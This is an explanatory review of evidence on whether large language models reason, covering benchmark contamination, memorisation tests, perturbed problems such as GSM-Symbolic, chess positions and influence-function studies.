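# Evidence that large language models reason in specific tasks, and how far it generalises

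## What it means to say that a language model reasons

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. LLMs now solve problems that people solve by reasoning, such as school arithmetic, olympiad mathematics, planning tasks and logic puzzles. Researchers disagree about whether the models also solve them by reasoning, and about whether success on one kind of problem predicts success on another. Some of this disagreement is about the evidence, and much of it is about what "reasoning" means.

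### How models came to write out their steps

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It takes in the text so far, up to some maximum length L, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{t-L}, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. During training, developers run the model over existing text and change $\theta$ a little at a time to give a higher probability to the token that came next. To produce new text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

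An LLM makes one pass through its network for each token it writes, so the amount of computation per token is fixed. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. A chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, gets around this limit because each extra token adds another pass, with earlier results as input. In 2022 researchers found that they could get an ordinary LLM to write a chain of thought by showing it worked examples, or just by asking it to think step by step.

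A reasoning model is an LLM that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe the training using the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes attempts at each problem, including both the steps and an answer. The program checks the answers, and the developers update the model's parameters to make attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Because the program checks only the answer, a chain of thought that contains a mistake can still earn full reward if the answer is correct. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger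 Problems*, models at the start of 2025 wrote out their steps only when prompted to, but most new ones now do so by default.

### Behaviour and process

Calling a system a "reasoning model" somewhat prejudges whether it reasons. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, describe human reasoning as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge, and note that researchers usually assess reasoning in LLMs by their outputs because their internal workings are so hard to interpret. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a similar working definition and contrasts LLMs with older symbolic AI, in which programmers wrote the rules of logic into the system and anyone could inspect them.

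A system reasons in the behavioural sense if it reaches conclusions that follow from the information it gets. It reasons in the process sense if it computes intermediate results that depend on the structure of the problem and derives its conclusion from them. A printed table of every product up to 1,000 × 1,000 multiplies within that range in the behavioural sense, but not in the process sense, because it computes nothing. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) traces the field's preference for behavioural evidence to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of their outputs. Konigsberg reads this as a decision about which evidence counts, one that has shaped AI research since.

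Some researchers would not say that LLMs reason in the process sense. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, observes that an LLM is formally a Markov kernel, a function from a bounded context to a probability distribution over what comes next. Training fits this function to regularities in the data, but the training objective does not enforce logic. What looks like logic is therefore a statistical regularity that happens to hold, and Højer prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample.

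The formal description of a language model as a Markov kernel is correct, but it also fits any program that reads a bounded text and outputs a next token, including one that contains a theorem prover. The description specifies the network's inputs and outputs but not how the network gets from one to the other, so it doesn't answer the process question.

### The argument and its premises

Suppose a model does well on a set of grade-school word problems. The conclusion people want to draw is that it reasons in this task context, meaning this bounded kind of problem with its own format, vocabulary and rules. To get there they need four premises:

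1. The model answers the problems correctly.
2. It did not recall the answers from copies or near-copies of the problems in its training data.
3. Its answers stay right when only the surface of a problem changes, and change to the new right answer when the structure changes.
4. An internal process carries out steps relevant to the problem, and the answer depends on those steps.

A claim about reasoning in general needs one more:

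5. The same process works in other task contexts.

A claim that a model reasons in the behavioural sense needs only the premises before the one about internal process. The general claim needs the last premise, which people often leave out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, criticises this omission in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 lecture. She quotes a group of AI scholars who say that a system that solves olympiad problems has not necessarily reached expert mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability that the problems never test.

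Højer gives the premise about changed problems a mathematical form. Write $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the model's distribution over continuations of a text $x$, and let $t$ be a rewording that preserves the logic. The model is approximately invariant under rewording if

$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $V$ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. The other half concerns rules of inference. If $y$ follows from $x$ by some rule, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, and should go on doing so under rewordings. Small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are good. Taken literally the first condition is too strict for models that write out their steps, because a problem about Priya ought to produce different text from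 the same problem about Maya. Applied to final answers only, it is what most experiments on reworded problems measure. Højer warns that even a perfect score would show only that the function is stable, which is a fair reason for keeping the premise about internal process separate.

### One word problem, three ways of answering it

A language model is given this problem: *Maya has 12 apples. She gives 5 to Tom and then buys 3 more. How many apples does Maya have?* It could arrive at the answer, 10, in at least three ways.

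It could recall the answer, because the problem or something very close to it stood in the training data with "10" after it. It could match a template: problems of the form "has a, gives b, buys c" come out as a − b + c, so put in the numbers. Or it could infer the answer, working out sentence by sentence what happens to Maya's apples, from 12 to 7 to 10. On the original problem nobody can tell these apart. Small alterations pull them apart:

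| Alteration | Right answer | Recall gives | Template gives | Inference gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maya becomes Priya | 10 | 10 if a near match is enough, otherwise a guess | 10 | 10 |
| 12 becomes 14 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| "gives 5 to Tom" becomes "gets 5 from Tom" | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Changing the name tests only for the crudest kind of memory. If the number changes, a model that recalls the answer fails, but one that applies a template still passes. Only changing the relation distinguishes the template from inference, and only if the model has just this one template. A model with another template for "gets" would also answer 20.

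A defender of the template account can always add another template, but the number needed grows quickly with the length of the problem. With six kinds of event (giving, getting, buying, eating and so on), there are 6⁵ = 7,776 different sequences of five events, and each further event multiplies the number by six. At some length, no training set contains every sequence. A model that still solves problems of that length correctly must be choosing an operation for each sentence and carrying the running total forward, and nothing then distinguishes it from a model that infers.

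In the same example, finding the number 7 somewhere in the network's activity would be evidence against pure recall but not against the template, which also calculates 12 − 5. An experimenter would need to show that the word "gives" made the model subtract and that the final answer uses the 7, for instance by changing the internal 7 to an 8 and seeing the answer go from 10 to 11.

Wrong answers are harder to interpret than the table suggests. If the first sentence of a problem mentions 48,317 apples, a model may understand the story but get the subtraction wrong.

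### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists usually distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they show on a given occasion. The distinction goes back to Noam Chomsky in 1965. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student who freezes performs badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose a mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

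They complain that people who test LLMs apply the distinction in only one direction, checking whether a success was undeserved but rarely whether the test caused a failure. In one of their examples, Hu and Frank tested models' grammar by asking which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also by comparing the probabilities that the models assigned to each sentence. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, so the question itself was making the models do worse. In another example, researchers had reported that people beat LLMs on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A reasoning model that fails with a small allowance of tokens may also solve the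 same problem with a larger one.

The classic case of success without competence is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. In Mitchell's retelling, a board of inquiry found no fraud, but the psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that the horse failed whenever it couldn't see the questioner's face or the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been responding to small changes of expression, and it took a control experiment to show that his correct answers weren't evidence of arithmetic.

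One experiment with LLMs has shown both kinds of error. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". The researchers asked three reasoning models to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. When the models received the grids as arrays of numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right at its medium setting, against 73.0% for people, who worked from pictures. But the models' rules were often odd. In a puzzle where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by the value of their colour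 code, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the codes are arbitrary, and no person looking at colours would think of ordering them. Mitchell reports that the models stated the intended rule for about 70% of the puzzles they solved, and people for about 90%.

When the tasks were shown as images, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% without programming tools, yet a substantial share of the models' stated rules captured the intended idea. The models often couldn't work out the size of the grid. Someone judging by accuracy alone would have overrated the models on text and underrated them on images. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are out of date, but asking for the rule as well as the answer is still just as useful.

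The phrase "under ideal conditions" weakens the distinction, because it lets someone defending a model's ability blame every failure on the conditions. Researchers can test that explanation by naming the missing condition, such as enough tokens, examples or a readable format, then supplying it and checking whether accuracy recovers. If it doesn't, the failure still counts against the model.

### Kambhampati, Mitchell and Bubeck

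In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* set out several researchers' views on AI reasoning. None of them denied that reasoning models produce accurate and significant results, but they disagreed about what produces those results.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on planning at Arizona State University, thinks that apparent reasoning in language models is mostly a kind of memory. In his 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he called it "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns stored records, an LLM reconstructs something plausible from similar material, so it can answer questions that did not appear word for word in its training data. He compared testing a model's reasoning to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The question may once have revealed how a candidate thinks, but now it reveals whether the candidate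 has studied lists of interview questions. Quanta Magazine reports that by 2026 he placed the models "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though nearer to pattern matching. On this account, a chain of thought helps a model retrieve an answer even if the words don't make sense, much as muttering to yourself can jog your memory. Kambhampati supports this with experiments in which models trained on wrong steps still reached right answers.

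Some independent evidence supports the idea that reasoning helps a model recall facts. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by Google Research and the Technion in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Longer thinking recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models could not produce directly. But these were factual questions that could be answered only from memory, so the result doesn't carry over to the apples example.

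Kambhampati supplied a test that could count against his own thesis that language models do approximate retrieval. He took planning problems and replaced the names of objects and actions, which keeps the logic the same but makes retrieval much harder. GPT-4's accuracy collapsed, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. It would be strong evidence against approximate retrieval if a model kept its accuracy under such renaming, on problems too long and varied to have close relatives in the training data, or if researchers found a general algorithm at work inside the network. Original proofs already rule out retrieval of a finished answer. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, cites one such proof against the old "parrot" label. Kambhampati replies that a model can stitch remembered steps together into something that a checker then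 verifies, though it is unclear how much of this stitching still counts as retrieval. He has also told Science News, quoted in *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, that telling reasoning from memory is in general impossible. That is true if "memory" can mean anything, so the thesis is worth testing only in versions that specify what was retrieved and predict where retrieval should fail.

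Mitchell's concern is narrower and doesn't depend on a theory of what LLMs are. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, as with the colour codes, and then nobody knows when it will stop being right. She grants that this may not matter where people can check the result. AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, is useful even though it is a black box. The model's reasons matter when users can't check the result and have only its past performance to go on. Her concern would be much weaker if models stated the intended rules as often as people do, or if their accuracy held up on variants built to break the suspected shortcut. One such test would be to shuffle the colour codes in ConceptARC and see whether the answers change.

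One objection to the first of those tests is that a strategy unlike ours can still be a general one. Millière and Rathkopf call the opposite assumption "mechanistic chauvinism". A network might be able to add any two numbers by a method that no person uses. Beger and colleagues partly concede this, since they do not class unintended rules as incorrect. The shuffling is therefore the better experiment, because it tests whether the rule generalises, regardless of whether a person would use it.

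Sébastien Bubeck, of OpenAI, is much more dismissive of this criticism. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that in the proof "the model is reasoning like a human would". Apple researchers reported in a well-known 2025 paper that reasoning models collapse on long puzzles. Bubeck thinks the paper is wrong and attributes its result to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He says models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

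That last claim is easy to test. If current models still break down on those puzzles without the quirk, Bubeck is mistaken, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The likeness to human reasoning is harder to test. Bubeck told the magazine that anyone could read the chain of thought, but OpenAI published a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models. It would count against the likeness if the model showed a pattern of errors that people don't make, such as changing its answer when Maya becomes Priya, or if its internal work bypassed the written steps. Neither finding would settle whether the model reasons, because the four premises don't require it to reason as humans do.

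## Memorisation and contaminated tests

To show that a model reasoned its way to an answer, researchers have to rule out that it had memorised the answer. That is hard because developers train models on much of the public internet, where people post test questions with their solutions. Researchers call a test contaminated for a given model if the model's training data contained the test's questions or close copies of them.

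"Memorisation" covers several things, and only some of them count against a claim of reasoning. A model that answers the problem about Maya's 12 apples might draw on any of these:

- The same problem, with "10" after it. If the model repeats the 10, its answer is no evidence of reasoning.
- A near copy, in which Priya has 14 pears. The copy doesn't contain the answer but does contain the steps, so a right answer is weaker evidence than it would be on an unfamiliar problem.
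- Thousands of documents in which people subtract what someone gives away. A model can learn a method from these, and applying a learned method to new numbers is a kind of reasoning. Nobody says that a child can't subtract because a teacher showed her how.
- A stored fact that contradicts the prompt. If a story puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the model answers a question about the story with "Paris", it has ignored the information it was meant to reason from, even though no test question leaked.

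### New problems to match old ones

The most direct way to check whether models have memorised a public test is to write a similar new one. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and by mid-2024 the top models were scoring over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any LLM, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

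The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard, so the researchers matched them on the number of steps and the size of the answers. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time did about equally well on both. Even models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still got more than half of GSM1k right, so only a minor part of its GSM8K score was inflated.

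A drop doesn't prove that the test itself leaked, either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model was trained on it. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. They suspect that some developers trained on material resembling GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. The Llemma models' training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, but these models showed hardly any drop.

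### Questions with the end cut off

Another method tests whether a model has memorised the question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each of the 500 competition-style problems in MATH-500 and let them continue the text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the cut-off problems correctly. Meta's similarly sized Llama3.1-8B reproduced 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model reproduced none of the missing parts and answered 2% correctly.

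In one example, the researchers cut a problem down to "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full problem is to count the values of n for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B, a related model, filled in the missing text and gave the correct answer, 7, while Llama produced a different question.

Producing 2²⁴ when the question doesn't mention it is better evidence of recall than answering correctly without written steps, because the model couldn't have worked the number out from the question. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5 could answer about a fifth of a set of grade-school problems before writing any steps. It might have remembered those answers or worked them out internally.

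The Qwen result also changed the interpretation of a surprising finding, reported by other researchers in 2025, that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random, while Llama barely improved. One possible explanation was that almost any training would bring out reasoning habits Qwen already had. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement, then replaced MATH-500 with randomly generated arithmetic problems, which Qwen can't have seen. Only correct rewards produced steady gains on these problems.

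Part of the improvement on MATH-500 was only adaptation to the chat format of the questions, which had lowered the model's score before training. The rest comes from how the training algorithm treats tokens that are already probable. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits how far an update can move a token's probability, in this case to within 20% of the old value. With random rewards, the pushes up and down cancel out until a probability passes one of the limits, and then the algorithm pushes it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be pushed back from either side. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be pushed back up from the lower limit. Random rewards therefore make a model more likely to write what it was already likely to write, which on a memorised problem is the right answer.

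However, besides being new, the generated problems differ from MATH-500 in that their answers have many decimal places (one is 8586.00036544592), and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. So the experiment doesn't quite exclude a role for Qwen's mathematical ability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to how they change the variety of a model's outputs. It also points out that researchers have found Qwen's contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, not in the problems used for the extra training, but this doesn't remove the problem for improvements measured on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) repeated the cut-off test on other models and found weaker signs of memorisation in the newer Qwen3-8B, and none in Llama or OLMo. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) observes that a model can get better at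 returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

A model can be contaminated even when tests find no contamination. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on half the questions in each of several benchmarks, then tried ten detection methods. A further round of reinforcement learning concealed the contamination.

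### Near copies in the training data

Developers usually try to remove test questions from training data by deleting documents that share long strings of text with them. This misses documents that pose the same problem in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such documents in the data behind Olmo 3, an LLM whose developers publish its training data. They converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Then they took the closest matches to each test problem and had another LLM judge whether learning to solve each match would be enough to solve the test problem.

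They found at least one such near copy for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the near copies. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's logic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

The figure for MBPP is less worrying than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its near copy is other code that does the same thing, which most working programmers have also seen. To test how far the benefit of near copies extends, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on near copies of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the other half, which had no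 copies in the training. When near copies made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, roughly their natural rate, accuracy on the problems without copies still rose by 10–11 points.

So the model had learned something about how to solve MuSR problems, beyond the answers to particular ones. But its accuracy on related tests mostly stayed the same, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. The result supports a claim about MuSR problems and very little beyond them. However, the related test for MuSR may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning, since Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it and guessing gives about 24%.

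### Exams from before and after training

A model can't have memorised an exam written after its training data was collected. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 new problems each year, so researchers can compare a model's scores on an exam that was online during training with its scores on a later one.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models. Both got the same total number of tokens, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The two kinds of model did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025.

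The gap may be widening because the newer exams are harder and call for more of the reasoning that only the reasoning models do. Another explanation is that the older tests leaked into the training data, so the ordinary models could have recalled many of the answers, leaving the reasoning models little room to do better. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models scored lower. This favours leakage but isn't conclusive, because different people sit the exam each year and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The cut-off test gives more direct evidence of leakage for at least one model. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

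*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison routine by testing models on competitions as soon as the problems came out. It found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, but scores on the new exams were still high. On AIME 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 95.0%, compared with 84.4% for a person in the top 1% of entrants. GPT-5 came out after that exam, so contamination can't be ruled out. Some 2025 problems also had near copies online, but these were mostly the easier ones and can't account for such a high score. The models had considerable mathematical ability, even though leakage had exaggerated it.

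### Unfamiliar chess positions

Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to estimate what a model has seen. Chess makes this easier, because databases record which positions are common. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) uses 1,500 positions in three equal groups. The common positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make less familiar positions, the researchers started from the opening position, played ten random moves for each side and kept only positions that weren't in the database. For the least familiar group, they placed pieces on the board at random, following a few rules for valid positions.

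Each model read a position as a line of text and had to give the best move. With reasoning turned off or as low as it would go, two fairly recent models proposed illegal moves this often:

| Position | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Randomly placed pieces | 51.6% | 72.0% |

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. A player who understands how a bishop moves should be able to move it legally in a strange position too. The quality of the legal moves also fell, but that may just be because strange positions are harder to play well.

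Difficulty may also explain some of the illegal moves. Kings are probably more exposed when pieces are scattered at random, so more of the plausible-looking moves would be illegal. The researchers acknowledge that their groups of positions differ in more than familiarity, and they had no human players for comparison. They suggest repeating the test on rare positions that match common ones in material and in the number of legal moves.

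The models in the table also had almost no chance to write out their steps. When GPT-5 went from minimal to moderate reasoning, its average loss per move in the random positions fell from roughly 850 to 299 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with an illegal move counting as 1,000. In common positions it fell from about 51 to 12. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the proportional improvement was smaller in the random positions (65% against 77%) and took about five times as many tokens. They conclude that a chain of thought mainly amplifies memorisation. But the absolute improvement was far larger in the random positions, where there was least to remember, so their conclusion depends on measuring improvement proportionally. The evidence for a gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions is stronger, since the gap remained after the extra reasoning.

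### Stored facts against the text

Familiarity can also help or hurt a model that is reading a document. To build the *MemoReason* benchmark, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers, under rules that kept the text coherent. If an article divides 14 casualties into 9 injured and 5 dead, for example, the new numbers must also add up.

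All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the text, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop for every model. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.67% to 92.30%.

If the models had been answering from memory, they should often have given the real-world answer to questions about the fictitious text. But when a model got a reasoning question wrong on the fictitious versions, its answer matched the real one in only 1.0–3.2% of cases. Recalling facts also can't explain 92% accuracy on documents about invented people.

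It isn't clear why familiarity helps. Accuracy also fell on questions whose answers the text states outright, so models may partly be struggling to keep track of unfamiliar names and numbers, before any reasoning starts. Conflict with stored knowledge lowered accuracy further. Accuracy was lowest when Tighidet and colleagues replaced around half of the names and numbers, and partly recovered when they replaced all of them. A text that mixes the real Apollo programme with invented dates seems to be harder than one about an entirely invented programme.

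### Tracing answers back to documents

All these methods infer what a model learned from how it behaves. An influence function instead estimates how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. The exact way to find out would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The estimate asks what would happen if document $x$ counted for slightly more in training:

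$$\mathcal{I}_f(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)$ is the loss on the document, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The last factor, with the minus sign, gives the direction in which training on $x$ moves the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and its inverse shrinks the movement in directions where that loss curves steeply. The first factor measures how much the resulting shift changes $f$, the log-probability of the model's answer. A large positive score means the document made the answer more likely. For a model with billions of parameters, $H$ is too big to compute, so researchers approximate it.

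In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved finding the slope of a line, solving a simple equation or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

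The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. This wasn't simply because the answers were missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found documents containing steps of the solution, but these documents had little influence.

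The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. For every slope question, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for calculating a slope. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This would be expected if the models were applying a learned procedure, and it counts against the idea that they were piecing together remembered answers.

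Ruis and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this evidence. Their 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though the researchers think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The study also ignored the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and used only kinds of question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. The result shows that LLMs can work from procedures on easy problems, but not how often they do so on hard ones.

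### Memorising and generalising together

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models memorise, reason or do both. It uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". Bob can't be a knight, because then Ann would be one too and her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", then Ann is the knave and Bob is the knight. A model that has only memorised the original puzzle will get the changed one wrong.

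The researchers turned this into a score:

$$\text{memorisation} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model can still solve after a small change to the puzzle. The memorisation score is high when a model solves many puzzles but fails on their variants.

They then trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. The models memorised heavily, with memorisation scores of around 50% on the eight-person training puzzles. But they also got better at puzzles they had never seen, including puzzles with more or fewer people than those in training. As training went on, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, but when puzzles it had solved were changed, it failed a smaller share of them.

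These two trends can occur together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 training puzzles but fails the variants of 32 of them, for a score of 0.32. After more training, it solves all 100 but fails 50 of the variants. Its score has risen to 0.50, but it also solves 50 variants, up from 8.

GPT-4o-mini also learned from 10,000 eight-person puzzles that came with answers but no explanations. Its accuracy on new eight-person puzzles rose from near zero to 52%. There are about 10²⁴ such puzzles, so its training can have covered only a tiny fraction of them, and the chance of guessing all eight roles correctly is 1 in 256. Stored associations still caused errors. When Xie and colleagues changed the rules so that knights lie, the trained models got almost every puzzle wrong.

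The same model can therefore recall the answer to one puzzle and work out the next. A model's score on a test it has memorised is nearly useless, but the memorisation isn't evidence that the model can't reason. Xie and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would still solve a puzzle after a change, using the puzzle's text and what the model wrote. Their predictions were better than chance but often wrong, so the only reliable way to find out was to change the puzzle and ask the model again.

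## Changed numbers, wording and prompt format

Researchers change a question and ask it again to find out what the answer depends on, as with Maya's apples. A good test needs both edits that keep the meaning and edits that change it. If only the names changed, a model that ignored every edit would get a perfect score. A model that treated every edit as important would notice each change of meaning but make mistakes when given new names.

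Changing the numbers in a problem falls between the two, because it changes the answer but not the method. The best-known experiment of this kind was presented as evidence that LLMs don't reason.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, into templates. A template has slots in place of names and numbers, with rules that keep the filled-in question sensible. One of their questions, shortened, would look like this as a template:

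> A call from a [phone] costs *a* dollars a minute. After *t* minutes the price drops to *b* dollars a minute. What does a call of *n* minutes cost?

The answer is *at* + *b*(*n* − *t*), as long as *b* is less than *a* and *t* is less than *n*. Two ways of filling the slots give two variants:

| Phone | *a* | *t* | *b* | *n* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone booth | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 60 | 31.00 |
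| Hotel room | 0.80 | 15 | 0.30 | 40 | 19.50 |

The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled each template in 50 ways to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, which they ran on 25 models. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. Microsoft's Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, and one of the Mistral models from 42.0% to 30.5%. Scores also varied between versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

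Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that LLMs imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Their results don't support this for the strongest models. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the variants, and the leading models' scores had similarly held up on the newly written problems of GSM1k.

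Some of the published scores also look wrong. Five pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions, have identical average scores and standard deviations on the variants. That is very unlikely for models whose results differ elsewhere in the same table. One of the pairs includes Gemma-7b, which has the largest reported drop, from 50.0% to 25.6%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. The phone call might get a third price after 25 minutes, and then a 25% discount on bills above 10 dollars. With both additions, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8% and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%, while OpenAI's o1-preview stayed at about 94%. The researchers count the falling scores as evidence of pattern matching. But the additions change the problem and create more chances for error, so a solver that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes would also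 be expected to score lower.

### Fifty versions of one question

A model that can't handle prices that change partway through a call will probably fail most of the 50 versions of the phone question. Those failures all come from one weakness, so an analysis that treats them as separate pieces of evidence will greatly understate the uncertainty.

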